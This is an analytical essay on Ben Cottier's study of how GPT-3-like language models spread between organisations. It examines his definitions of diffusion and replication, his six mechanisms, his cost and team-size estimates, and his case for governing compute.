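# Ben Cottier's Definitions and Models of AI Diffusion

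## What Cottier set out to study and the earlier work he used

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is a sequence of nine posts in which Ben Cottier examines how AI language models spread from the organisation that first builds them to other companies, universities, governments and individuals. He published it on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2022 and in January 2023 on LessWrong, another forum with many readers who work on AI risk. He calls this spread "diffusion", and the term covers trained models as well as the code, datasets and research ideas used to make them. His main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. He wanted to know who later built similar models, how long that took, and what helped or hindered the people who tried.

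Cottier wrote *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, his first major project in AI governance, while he was a fellow on the AI governance and strategy team at the think tank Rethink Priorities. He later joined the research group Epoch AI. He reports in Rethink Priorities' summary of the work that it took about 500 hours, most of them between April and August 2022. He interviewed or emailed about 30 people, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. He mostly could not get information from the people who had built the nine models in his case studies, so many of his figures are estimates, and some of his ranges span a factor of ten. Separate posts cover using GPT-3-like models, building them, the causes of their spread, developers' publication decisions, and policy. The second post contains his definitions and his argument for why diffusion matters.

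### Models, weights and access

A language model is a program that predicts text. Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2022), which was Cottier's starting point, compares training such a model to a game of guessing the missing word. Developers feed the model text from the internet, the model predicts the next word, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers according to how good the prediction was. These numbers, called weights or parameters, hold what the model has learned. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes. The best chip for this work in 2022 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so someone who obtained the weights would need several such chips to run the model comfortably.

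OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface) rather than releasing the model's weights. Customers send text over the internet to computers OpenAI controls and get the model's continuation back. OpenAI can monitor their use and cut off their access. People who have the weights don't face these limits. They can run the model as fast as their hardware allows, study its internals, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data.

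Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. They measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, also written as 3E23.

### Why he thought diffusion matters

Cottier was ultimately concerned with "transformative AI", a term he took from Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cottier did not think GPT-3 was close to that. He studied it because the way models spread might stay roughly the same until transformative AI arrives, and because transformative AI might resemble a much larger language model. He thought the history would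 improve people's guesses even if neither turned out to be true. He had doubts about the first reason because simply extending spending trends implied a leading system costing around $1 trillion by 2032, and he expected fewer imitators and more secrecy at that price.

Cottier thought diffusion could bring transformative AI sooner, because even the leading developer saves time when it can read its rivals' results instead of finding them itself. AI research has too many directions for one group to reach every insight first, and extra funding does not produce insights at a reliable rate.

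Diffusion also affects who leads AI development and by how much. Cottier calls one way this happens "drafting", after racers who stay close behind another to benefit from the reduced air pressure. An AI developer can stay close behind the leader and use the methods, tools and datasets that diffuse from it. A developer too far behind will not understand these new artifacts well enough to use them. Some developers might choose to stay second for a while because it is cheaper.

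In "leapfrogging", a follower overtakes the leader. For example, a developer called Alpha might publish a result, and Beta, which has fewer resources overall but more expertise in one relevant area, might improve on it before Alpha does. Cottier says this is arguably the main purpose of an open research community. He worries about it in AI because closer competition tends to reduce caution and because the new leader may be less benevolent.

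Cottier gives no measured case of either drafting or leapfrogging. At the end of the sequence, he leaves open whether developers behind the leader actually save much money through diffusion, and what examples there are of one developer overtaking another. Both ideas are best read as seemingly plausible hypotheses about AI competition that he had not yet tested.

His last concern is the number of contenders. If artifacts spread easily, no developer gets far ahead and newcomers can catch up, so more organisations come within reach of transformative AI. Any one of them might then deploy a dangerous system on its own, and it gets harder for them to agree as their interests multiply. He also notes an opposing effect, since an organisation that only wants to use a model has less reason to build one if a good one is already available. Companies competing for sales and states competing for security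 would still have reasons to build their own.

Cottier's best guess is that diffusion is harmful on balance by default, though he leaves a proper accounting to later work. More people work on improving and applying AI than on scrutinising it or making it safe, so he expects a general spread of artifacts to speed up improvement and application more. His intuition is also that causing harm with AI is easier than detecting and neutralising it. He grants that diffusion has benefits too. It lets outsiders check the work of the leading developers and hold them to account, and it lets more people build defences against misuse. It also gives models and datasets to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

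The argument from numbers is weaker than it looks, because the effect of a release depends on how much each group gains from it. Cottier's case studies led him to think that published weights did little for the top developers, who already had better models, and a good deal for outside researchers who had none. His verdict therefore fits the publication of new research insights better than the publication of weights. The risk of misuse could still support his verdict on weights, since malicious users who can't afford to train a model need them. But Cottier thought misaligned systems posed a larger total risk than catastrophic misuse, and he says he assumes this without arguing for it.

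Cottier does not want to stop diffusion altogether. He draws on differential technology development, which Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out in 2022. They argued that because some technologies reduce the risks of others, people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Cottier applies this to the spread of artifacts and suggests that developers could hold back those that do net harm and share those that help, such as tools that make it easier to follow good practice when deploying a model. He mostly leaves open which artifacts belong in which group. This is the hard part, because a dataset or a training tool can be equally useful to a safety researcher and a competitor.

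### What he took from earlier work

Cottier draws most on the work of Shevlane, who conducted 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. Shevlane studied how researchers' worries about risk change the way they share their work, and his first case was GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because of concerns about misuse. It then released progressively larger versions.

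Other people did not wait for OpenAI to release the largest GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, spent roughly 200 hours trying to build a copy, using about $43,000 worth of computing that Google let him use for free. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original. He had planned to release it anyway, but changed his mind when a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the field needed a norm of letting people be cautious. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published a model roughly equal to the largest GPT-2, and in September a team at Salesforce published a slightly larger one. OpenAI released its own in November. An interviewee at OpenAI admitted to Shevlane that these other models had contributed to the decision.

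GPT-3 was much harder to copy. Leahy had by then helped to found EleutherAI, a loose collective that set out to replicate it, and by February 2022 the group had built a model about one-ninth the size. GPT-3 was too big for a single chip, so the group had to split the model across many machines. Google could not spare enough computing power. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, then agreed to buy the hardware if EleutherAI tested it, but a global chip shortage delayed delivery. Shevlane calls the advantage this gave OpenAI a "compute moat". When most organisations cannot afford to train a model, the few that can have more say over how people use it. The OpenAI interviewee thought the moat around GPT-3 was tiny and would last "a year, at best".

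Cottier extended this history of releases and copying attempts to nine models, with estimates of dates, costs and team sizes. He also adopted the thesis's explanation that the chip maker NVIDIA published the code for its Megatron language model because the code encourages people to train models on NVIDIA's chips. Cottier adds that releasing the trained model would not have encouraged this, and might have reduced NVIDIA's sales because people could have used that model instead of training their own. Shevlane's interviewee at OpenAI said instead that NVIDIA withheld the model to avoid bad publicity. NVIDIA may have had both motives, and neither author had a statement from the company about its reasons.

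OpenAI published its own account of the GPT-2 release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman and colleagues. They expected the staged release to affect mainly the low to middle part of the range of malicious actors. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), offers a general explanation that would fit such a pattern. A publication does little for people who lack the skill to apply it or who are skilled enough to have discovered the same thing themselves. People between these extremes, in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, gain most. The zone differs for each part of a release. A new insight matters most to strong groups that had narrowly missed it, code matters more to weaker groups, and weights matter most to those who cannot pay for training.

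Cottier lists this paper in his bibliography, and his account of drafting relies on the same idea, that a follower has to be close enough to absorb what the leader lets out. Shevlane and Dafoe also make an argument that parallels his intuition about attack and defence. They argue, tentatively, that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. Software companies can usually fix a flaw in their code within weeks and send the fix to everyone, but misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which nobody can fix that way. For example, criminals have exploited people's trust in a familiar voice by imitating a chief executive over the telephone.

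Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to leave this out of the decision and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Cottier, by contrast, treats the chance of independent discovery as evidence about how much difference a publication made. The two positions are compatible as long as his estimates describe the past, but a laboratory that used them to justify its next release would be reasoning in the way Shevlane and Dafoe warn against.

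Cottier found models to study in two further sources. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues maintained a database of the parameters, data and training compute of machine-learning systems. Cottier filtered it for language models trained with more than 1E23 FLOP, then checked and ranked the results by hand. He also went through a list of recent Chinese language models from a then-unpublished survey by Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao.

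### Other meanings of diffusion

Social scientists were studying diffusion long before there were language models to study. Zvi Griliches traced the spread of hybrid corn across American farms in 1957, and Edwin Mansfield examined in 1961 how quickly firms imitate one another's new techniques. Everett Rogers, in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), described diffusion as a process of communication: news of an innovation passes over time, through particular channels, among the members of a social system. Frank Bass gave the process a simple equation in 1969:

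$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \left(p + q\,\frac{N}{m}\right)(m - N)$$

Here $m$ is the number of people who will eventually adopt a product and $N$ is the number who already have. $p$ represents people's tendency to adopt unprompted, and $q$ represents the influence of other people's example. If $q$ is larger than $p$, total adoption follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Michael Horowitz later applied the study of diffusion to military affairs in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010).

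Cottier does not mention any of these five authors in his bibliography or his list of open questions. The closest he comes to their work is a proposal to collect the time to open-source release for many AI breakthroughs, and a pointer to nuclear espionage as a historical precedent. His bibliography is incomplete, since it also omits Ding and Xiao, whom he cites in the text. Still, he seems unlikely to have borrowed from the five, because his question is different. Rogers and Bass mostly ask who chooses to adopt something already available, whereas in Cottier's cases plenty of organisations wanted a model like GPT-3 but could not make one. His nine hand-picked models are also not a population to which anyone could fit Bass's curve.

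Ding, whose survey Cottier used, uses "diffusion" differently in his own book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He means the adoption of a general-purpose technology throughout an economy, and he argues that this does more for a country's power than being first to invent it. If one company kept its model's weights secret and half the firms in the country used its API, the technology would be widely diffused in Ding's sense, but the model would hardly have diffused in Cottier's. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence in firms*, which deals with grants, business advice and on-the-job training, uses the word in a sense close to Ding's.

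Recent policy documents and adoption reports use "AI diffusion" in both senses. The US Commerce Department's "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" of January 2025 was a set of export controls on advanced chips and model weights, whereas Microsoft's AI diffusion reports of 2025 and 2026 estimate how many people use AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use the term in a sense close to Cottier's when they discuss attempts to control how AI systems diffuse. They argue that such control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommend that governments and others put more effort into reducing the harm from whatever level of diffusion occurs.

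## How he defines diffusion, replication and emulation

Cottier calls the models, code, datasets and ideas that diffuse "artifacts", meaning products of AI research or development. He leaves out the know-how that people carry in their heads, such as a researcher's hunch that an idea is worth trying. He thinks studying how know-how spreads could be useful, but he doesn't attempt it.

Diffusion occurs when an actor (a company, a university, a government or a single person) acquires an artifact that another actor already has. Cottier deliberately keeps "acquires" vague, so that it covers both downloading a model's weights and obtaining a different model that does roughly the same job. He chose "diffusion" over "proliferation", another term used in writing on AI risk, because it seemed less value-laden. He did not want to imply that the language models of 2022 were as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

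The broad sense of "acquires" suits his purpose. If the worry is that more organisations will have a powerful system, it matters little whether they copied the leader's files or built something equivalent. But the definition fits poorly when two organisations end up with similar models without anything having passed between them.

### Six mechanisms

A "diffusion mechanism" is the final means by which an actor gets the artifact. The word "final" excludes things that only help the actor get it. Training a replica can be the final means of acquiring a model, but getting more computing power can't, because it only makes the training possible. One model can also spread by different mechanisms in turn. Meta's AI laboratory acquired OPT-175B by replication, training it to match GPT-3, and other researchers then acquired it by open publication when Meta gave them access to the weights.

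In open publication, the original developers release the artifact or agree to its release. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM this way in July 2022. Anyone with 329 gigabytes of free storage could download the 176-billion-parameter model. Meta was more cautious with *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), releasing versions with up to 66 billion parameters but offering the 175-billion-parameter one only on request, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry.

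A leak makes an artifact public without the permission of all its original developers. Cottier's example is a person who receives a model's weights under an agreement not to publish them, and publishes them anyway. He knew of no such case, but he was only 60% confident that nobody had leaked OPT-175B this way. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA, a later Meta model that researchers could also get on request.

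Theft means taking information or artifacts from the developer, for example by hacking into its servers and copying the model files. Cottier knew of no theft of a GPT-3-like model. Two people he cites, who worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, did not think of any real case of model theft either, although a fully successful theft would go undetected. Extortion means using a threat to make another actor hand something over. Cottier gives no example, but a criminal group might threaten to publish a company's private records unless it supplied a model.

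The other two mechanisms involve building a new model. Replication means training one to match a particular existing model. Incremental research means making a relatively small change to an existing method and getting a comparable or better result. Cottier's examples of incremental research include DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, and Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from the Israeli startup AI21 Labs, which breaks text into units from a larger vocabulary than GPT-3's.

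Cottier is 80% confident that open publication, replication and incremental research were the most common and most important mechanisms in his cases. He admits that his method made these mechanisms easier to find, because researchers write papers about what they build and release, while thieves hide what they take. Finding no theft in his cases is therefore weak evidence that theft was rare.

Cottier treats multiple discovery separately, as two actors reaching the same idea or result independently, probably in part because both drew on the same earlier work. The more likely this is, the less difference a publication makes. Publishing saves a second laboratory at most a month if it was already a month away from the same result, but may save others years if nobody else was close. He estimates that without the published papers on GPT-3 and the research behind it, another actor would have taken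 six months to produce a model of similar ability. His 90% interval runs from one to 18 months, so the papers may have made little difference or saved competitors more than a year.

He also distinguishes mechanisms from inputs and factors. Inputs are the compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent a developer needs to build a model. A factor makes diffusion easier or harder in a particular case, often by helping an actor get an input. When EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3, the mechanism was replication and the input it lacked was compute. CoreWeave's decision to supply computing for free was an accelerating factor. Cottier's example of a hindering factor is hardware failures, which forced Zhang and colleagues to restart the training of OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times in two months.

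Cottier says he has no clearly defined baseline for "easier" or "harder" and used his own judgement to decide which factors were notable. Something can also be both an artifact that spreads and a factor in the spread of other artifacts. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM code, for example, spread by open publication and was a factor in the spread of the models that other developers trained with it.

### What counts as replication

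Replication has the most exact definition of the six. The developers must start from random weights, so adjusting a copy of the original doesn't count. They must intend to replicate that particular model and use an identical architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and calculations that turns input text into a prediction. Their model must score within two percentage points of the original on the benchmarks for which both have scores.

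OPT-175B is the only model Cottier counts as a successful replication of GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues at Meta started from random weights, aimed to "roughly match" the performance and sizes of the GPT-3 models, and report that their settings "largely follow" OpenAI's. The architecture differs slightly from GPT-3's. For example, OPT-175B uses a simple function called ReLU inside its layers, where GPT-3 uses a smoother one called GELU. Meta also assembled its own training data from books, news, web pages and Reddit conversations, which Cottier's definition allows because training data isn't part of it.

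Cottier's classification depends heavily on the developer's intent. He estimated that BLOOM, like OPT-175B, scored about two points below GPT-3, but he did not call BLOOM a replication, partly because BigScience had not presented it as one and partly because its training text was much more multilingual. Considering intent makes sense for studying how hard it is to copy a model deliberately, but it is irrelevant to someone who wants to use the weights.

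Cottier calls the two-point threshold "somewhat arbitrary". He chose it partly on intuition and partly because Zhang and colleagues had described OPT-175B as "comparable" to GPT-3. He therefore based the threshold partly on a model he then judged by it. OPT-175B only just passed, scoring about two points worse than GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks. His 90% interval for the gap was one to five points, and most of that range exceeds the threshold.

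Benchmark scores also vary too much for such a fine distinction. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Stanford researchers tested 30 models under common conditions. When they changed the worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3's score on one reading test ranged from 0.376 to 0.636. The format of multiple-choice questions also mattered. On a science test called OpenBookQA, OPT-175B and a model from Anthropic differed by 0.2 points when the researchers scored each answer separately, which is within Cottier's threshold. The gap exceeded the threshold in the other two formats. It was 2.8 points when the researchers corrected for how likely each answer was on its own, and 38.7 points when the models saw all the answers together.

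Averaging over 14 benchmarks reduces this noise, but it can't remove differences in method between laboratories. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce OpenAI's published score on one benchmark when they queried GPT-3 itself.

Two readers of the sequence raised a more basic objection, commenting that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse than GPT-3, whatever the benchmarks showed. One blamed "benchmark goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which researchers deliberately overfitted a small GPT-2 model to a set of tests. It scored 99.49 on a test of questions about stories, against 80.40 for GPT-4o, a far more capable model. There is no evidence that Meta did anything like this, but the result shows that models with matching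 scores can differ greatly in ability.

Cottier replied that if he were starting again, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. He did not have time to revise the rest of the text, so the sequence still describes OPT-175B as a replication.

The size of the gap is harder to settle, because OpenAI kept changing the GPT-3 that it offered to customers. One commenter raised this issue, but Cottier thought it was probably not significant, since Meta had mostly compared OPT-175B with OpenAI's published 2020 results. The dissatisfied users, however, may have been comparing it with a newer version. The Stanford tests included both versions. On a set of questions designed to expose social stereotypes, the newer GPT-3 answered 89.5% correctly, while the older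 one and OPT-175B each scored 40% or less. Compared with the older version, OPT-175B was better at summarising one set of news articles and clearly worse at recalling facts. Cottier was right to withdraw the label, but some of the difference users noticed may have come from OpenAI's later improvements.

He also uses "replicate" more loosely than his definition allows. In the fourth post, he calculates that a model with about 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 if its developers balanced model size and data better. He concludes that a group like EleutherAI seemed capable of "replicating" GPT-3 by December 2022. A model less than a tenth the size of GPT-3 can't have an identical architecture, so "replicating" here just means building an equally good model.

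### Training on another model's answers

Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of another, fits the definition of replication badly. Cottier counts a version of it, called model extraction, as replication. He points out that someone who does this has not taken the original files and still has to train a model, using the original's outputs instead of its training data. But the new model often has a different architecture, and many developers start from a model they already have instead of from random weights. When both are true, the new model fails two of the conditions for replication, regardless of its benchmark results.

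In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and train on them. Even if the accusation is correct, the resulting models would not be replicas of Claude under Cottier's definition. Anthropic has not published Claude's architecture, so nobody outside the company could knowingly reproduce it. The training might count as incremental research if Claude's answers were one input among many in an otherwise independent project. It might also count as theft, since Cottier's definition of theft covers information as well as artifacts.

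Cottier's list is hard to apply to some cases because it uses two criteria. Open publication, leak, theft and extortion differ in whether and how the original developer consented, while replication and incremental research differ in how closely the newcomer copied. Distillation without permission involves both criteria, but a single label can cover only one. Recording the technique and the developer's consent separately would be clearer for such cases.

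### Emulation and incremental research

Cottier does not include "emulation" among his definitions, although it is in the title of his fourth post, "The replication and emulation of GPT-3". His page at Rethink Priorities instead describes the post as covering what it took to "produce a GPT-3-like model from scratch". Headings inside the post refer to models that "emulate or replicate" GPT-3. Based on the models he discusses under those headings, emulating GPT-3 seems to mean building a model similar in kind and ability, whether or not the developer set out to copy it. Most of these models came from incremental research, including all nine GPT-3-like models he identified as preceding OPT-175B.

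Cottier recognises that incremental research does not strictly involve the same artifact passing from one actor to another. He includes it partly because an actor who can improve on a result could probably have replicated it, so the date of the improvement is evidence of how soon replication was possible. He also had few replications to study because the models had become so expensive, and the published work of rich developers helped make up for the shortage. Finally, the speed of incremental research affects how soon transformative AI arrives and how close the competition is.

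These are good reasons to study incremental research, but they don't show that it is a form of diffusion. Cottier calls it "weaker" evidence about replication, and evidence about a process isn't necessarily an instance of it. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM was clearly better than GPT-3. It counts as diffusion by Cottier's definition, because it gave Google a model that could do at least the same job as GPT-3. But it was also a model that OpenAI had not built, which most people would call progress.

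Cottier distinguishes diffusion from independent progress by whether earlier work influenced later work. Gopher is incremental research on GPT-3 if DeepMind built it because of GPT-3, but closer to multiple discovery if DeepMind would have built it anyway. Cottier judged this case by case, and the evidence could be ambiguous. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told him that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This suggests that DeepMind built Gopher sooner because of GPT-3, but doesn't show how much sooner.

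Cottier's own terms can avoid the problem. OpenAI's methods and results were artifacts that reached DeepMind through open publication, and DeepMind combined them with its own work to build a new model. On this description, the insight diffused but the model did not, so nobody has to decide how much of Gopher belongs to GPT-3. However, a count of diffused models would then leave out most of the organisations that had a model as good as GPT-3 by 2022, and those organisations were what Cottier most wanted to know about. His dates for incremental research are best read as showing when other developers became able to build such models, whatever had enabled them to.

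### Which models are "GPT-3-like"

To decide which models to count, Cottier defined a "GPT-3-like model" as a densely activated neural network trained to predict text autoregressively, meaning piece by piece from what came before. Its training must have used at least 1E23 FLOP of compute and enough data to roughly follow scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that predict how a model's errors fall as its size, data and compute grow. A shorter definition in Cottier's database requires compute "comparable to or greater than GPT-3", though the threshold in the full definition is only about a third of what GPT-3 used.

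This definition uses compute as a proxy for ability. Cottier calls the proxy flawed, because developers can waste any amount of compute. He defends it by arguing that they try to avoid waste, and that scaling laws connect compute to how well a model predicts text. He also had no fair way to compare the abilities of models in different languages, such as Chinese and English. Papers report different benchmarks, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it processed can estimate its compute.

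Parameter count would have been a worse criterion than training compute. PanGu-α, a Chinese model from Huawei and its partners, has 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but Cottier estimates that its developers used only about 5E22 FLOP to train it. He left it out of the GPT-3-like group and was 90% confident that it was clearly less capable than GPT-3. The Stanford researchers also found that parameter count predicted accuracy poorly across model families. They expected training compute to predict it better but had too little data to check.

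A sharp threshold is still awkward when compute estimates are rough. For HyperClova, a model from the South Korean company Naver, Cottier found one estimate of 5.4E22 FLOP, below the threshold, and others of around 5E23, above it. He trusted the higher ones and counted the model. The threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. His hypothetical 15-billion-parameter equivalent of GPT-3 would need about 1.05E23 FLOP, which only just qualifies. With slightly better methods, developers could match GPT-3 using too little compute to meet the definition.

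The requirement that models be "densely activated" now excludes many more models than it did when Cottier wrote. A dense model uses its whole network to process each piece of text, while a sparse "mixture-of-experts" model contains many alternative sections, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. Cottier left sparse models out to keep his study manageable, and described his boundaries as somewhat artificial. Sparse models were already available when he wrote. Zhang and colleagues mention that Meta had earlier released some with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, although the compute threshold would probably have excluded those anyway.

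Since then, sparse designs have become common among the leading models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3E24 FLOP, ten times the figure for GPT-3. It still isn't GPT-3-like by Cottier's definition, because it isn't dense. Anyone extending his database to the present would have to drop the density requirement, but could keep the compute threshold, because training compute includes only the arithmetic that a model actually performs.

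## Four inputs that limit who can build a model

Few of the organisations that wanted a model like GPT-3 could build one. Cottier attributes this to the four inputs they needed: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent.

Compute means either the number of operations a developer performs, counted in FLOP, or the hardware that performs them. The FLOP needed to train a model are roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of text it processes. More chips deliver more FLOP in the same time. Up to a point they also deliver more FLOP per dollar, because a developer with too few chips has to keep moving parts of a large model in and out of the chips' memory.

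Data can mean the amount of text a model processes in training or the size of the dataset that text comes from. The two differ when developers reuse text or leave some unused. For GPT-3, OpenAI went through one dataset 3.4 times and used less than half of another. Cottier finds dataset size more useful because compute already includes the amount of text processed. Data quality also matters. He defines it as how relevant the examples are to the abilities the developer wants and how varied they are, though he acknowledges that this definition is vague.

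Algorithmic insights come in two kinds. The first is a better algorithm, such as the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that GPT-3 uses. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the Transformer beat an older translation system with 61 times less training compute. The second kind is knowing how to use existing algorithms well. Cottier's example is scaling laws, from which developers learned that making the same kind of model larger would keep improving it.

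Cottier usually uses "talent" to mean a team's average skill multiplied by its size. He has no unit for skill, so this is a way of thinking about teams rather than a measurement. Talent also affects the other inputs, since good engineers get more out of the same chips and good researchers find more insights.

### What the inputs cost

Cottier's main estimates, as published by Rethink Priorities, compare GPT-3 with OPT-175B, which he considered its replica at the time. His 90% intervals are in brackets.

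| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The core team includes the people who built the model and ran the main benchmarks, but not those who only studied its biases or social effects. Cottier thought the team needed at least two years of combined experience training models with billions of parameters. About 40% of its members would be engineers who keep the training running across many chips.

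Cottier attributes most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final training run to better chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100, and Meta used the newer A100, which rented for a similar price in 2022. The A100 has 2.5 times the peak speed and 2.5 times the memory, and he says it can be up to six times more efficient. That figure is probably too high. A developer using chips with less memory needs more of them to hold the model, but the extra chips also add computing power, so the memory advantage shouldn't count in full on top of the speed advantage.

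For an average project to build a GPT-3-like model, Cottier estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as labour (90% interval 3 to 81). He put the raw text for GPT-3's dataset at $660,000, and total compute at 31 times that (7 to 97). In another post, he puts compute at 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries, while a ratio of 16 would imply 94%. With estimates this uncertain, the average share need not match the share implied by the average ratio.

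The labour figure included salaries but not benefits or the cost of finding people with rare skills. In Cottier's example, ten engineers on $150,000 a year cost $750,000 for six months. If the best ones insist on contracts of a year or two, they cost between $1.5M and $3M, which is comparable to the cost of OPT-175B's final run.

In his later work, staff account for a much larger share of costs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the full development costs of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research and development staff made up 29–49% of the total, or 19–33% excluding equity. The two models in the table above are among these four, so larger teams on newer projects don't fully explain the difference.

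Some of the difference between the 2022 and 2024 estimates comes from accounting. The 2022 estimates used the price of renting chips. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues instead counted the value each model's chips lost while developers were using them, about 32% of a chip's value per year of use. Rental prices gave training costs about twice as high on average, so the newer method lowers the compute bill and raises staff's share of the total, even if nobody's pay changes. To estimate staff costs, they started with everyone credited on each model's paper and assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the model.

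Neither method gives the entry cost for a newcomer who has to buy the hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 used up $40M of hardware value and energy, but that the chips and other equipment cost $800M to buy. The smaller figure applies only to a company that can use or sell the chips afterwards.

Cottier told TIME that he expected labour's share to shrink if developers kept using more compute. Spending on compute has grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also includes an estimate by Amelia Michael and Cottier that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. These figures leave out research staff, so they don't show whether Cottier was right about labour's share.

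### Why he would govern compute first

Cottier compared compute, data and algorithmic insights as inputs that governments or developers might restrict, and judged compute the most promising. He expected more compute to remain crucial to progress even if AI methods changed completely, and he thought access to it was the easiest to control. He also found that the cost of compute had helped prevent the weights of GPT-3-like models from becoming public for about two years. He still wanted some effort to go into limiting access to datasets and algorithmic insights.

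Cottier left the details of controlling compute to earlier work. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the usual argument that compute can be controlled because developers have trained large models in single data centres full of closely linked chips, which are easy to detect and belong to few organisations. Data and ideas are harder to control because people can copy them very easily. But the same paper warns that developers may become able to train large models across many separate sites, which would make the compute harder to find.

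Cottier's comparison omits talent, although he ranked it as the second-largest obstacle to building these models. The omission matters more given the larger staff share in the 2024 estimates. That larger share doesn't make talent easier to govern, though, because restricting where engineers work is much more intrusive than restricting chip sales.

### How skill substitutes for money

A better team can train the same model on a smaller budget. Cottier expressed this as a formula for the total compute budget, *B*:

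$$B = \frac{K \times Q \times P \times d}{U}$$

*Q* is the FLOP in the final training run, and *P* is the list price of renting enough chips to perform one FLOP at their top speed. No team keeps its chips at top speed, so the formula divides by the utilization *U*, the fraction of top speed the chips achieve. The price fraction *d* is the fraction of the list price the developer pays. Cottier uses 0.63 for a one-year rental commitment and assumes 0.3 for a developer that owns its chips. The multiplier *K* covers experiments, failed runs and testing, so *K* = 2 means the whole project used twice the compute of the final run.

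He then collects the three quantities that he thinks improve with talent into a "talent factor", *F*:

$$F = \frac{U}{K \times d} \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Q = \frac{B \times F}{P}$$

GPT-3's final run took 3.14 × 10⁸ petaFLOP (one petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). Renting A100s from Google in 2022 cost about $0.0026 per petaFLOP, or roughly $2.90 per chip per hour. At that list price and with perfect utilization, the final run would cost about $816,000. Dividing this cost by a team's budget gives the talent factor the team needs.

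| Budget | *F* needed | Cottier's example | *F* reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | 0.82 | *U* = 0.5, *K* = 2, *d* = 0.3 | 0.83 |
| $3M | 0.27 | *U* = 0.4, *K* = 4, *d* = 0.35 | 0.29 |
| $10M | 0.082 | *U* = 0.3, *K* = 5, *d* = 0.63 | 0.095 |

Only a top laboratory could manage the first row. The only team Cottier knew of that had reached a utilization of 0.5 was Google's, with PaLM, and *K* = 2 means getting the model almost right on the first attempt. He thought a startup with at least $10M in capital and four experienced engineers could manage the second row. Four people with two years of relevant experience between them could manage the third, though they would need a sponsor to pay the $10M. EleutherAI had reported a utilization of 0.38 on a smaller model, with two people doing most of the work.

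His published conclusion is slightly more cautious than the first row. He says a budget of $2M (90% interval $0.5M to $5M) would have restricted the task to three to seven laboratories in 2022. He was more than 80% confident that Google Research, DeepMind and OpenAI were among them.

"Talent factor" is a misleading name for *d*, which mostly reflects whether a team owns its chips. If the excellent team in the first row had to rent chips at list price, its factor would fall to 0.25 and it would need about $3.3M. If the inexperienced team in the third row owned its hardware, it would need only about $4.1M. Cottier justifies combining skill and hardware ownership on the grounds that the most talented people tend to work for companies with data centres. That is true, but the combined factor can't separate the advantage of skill from the advantage of working for a rich company.

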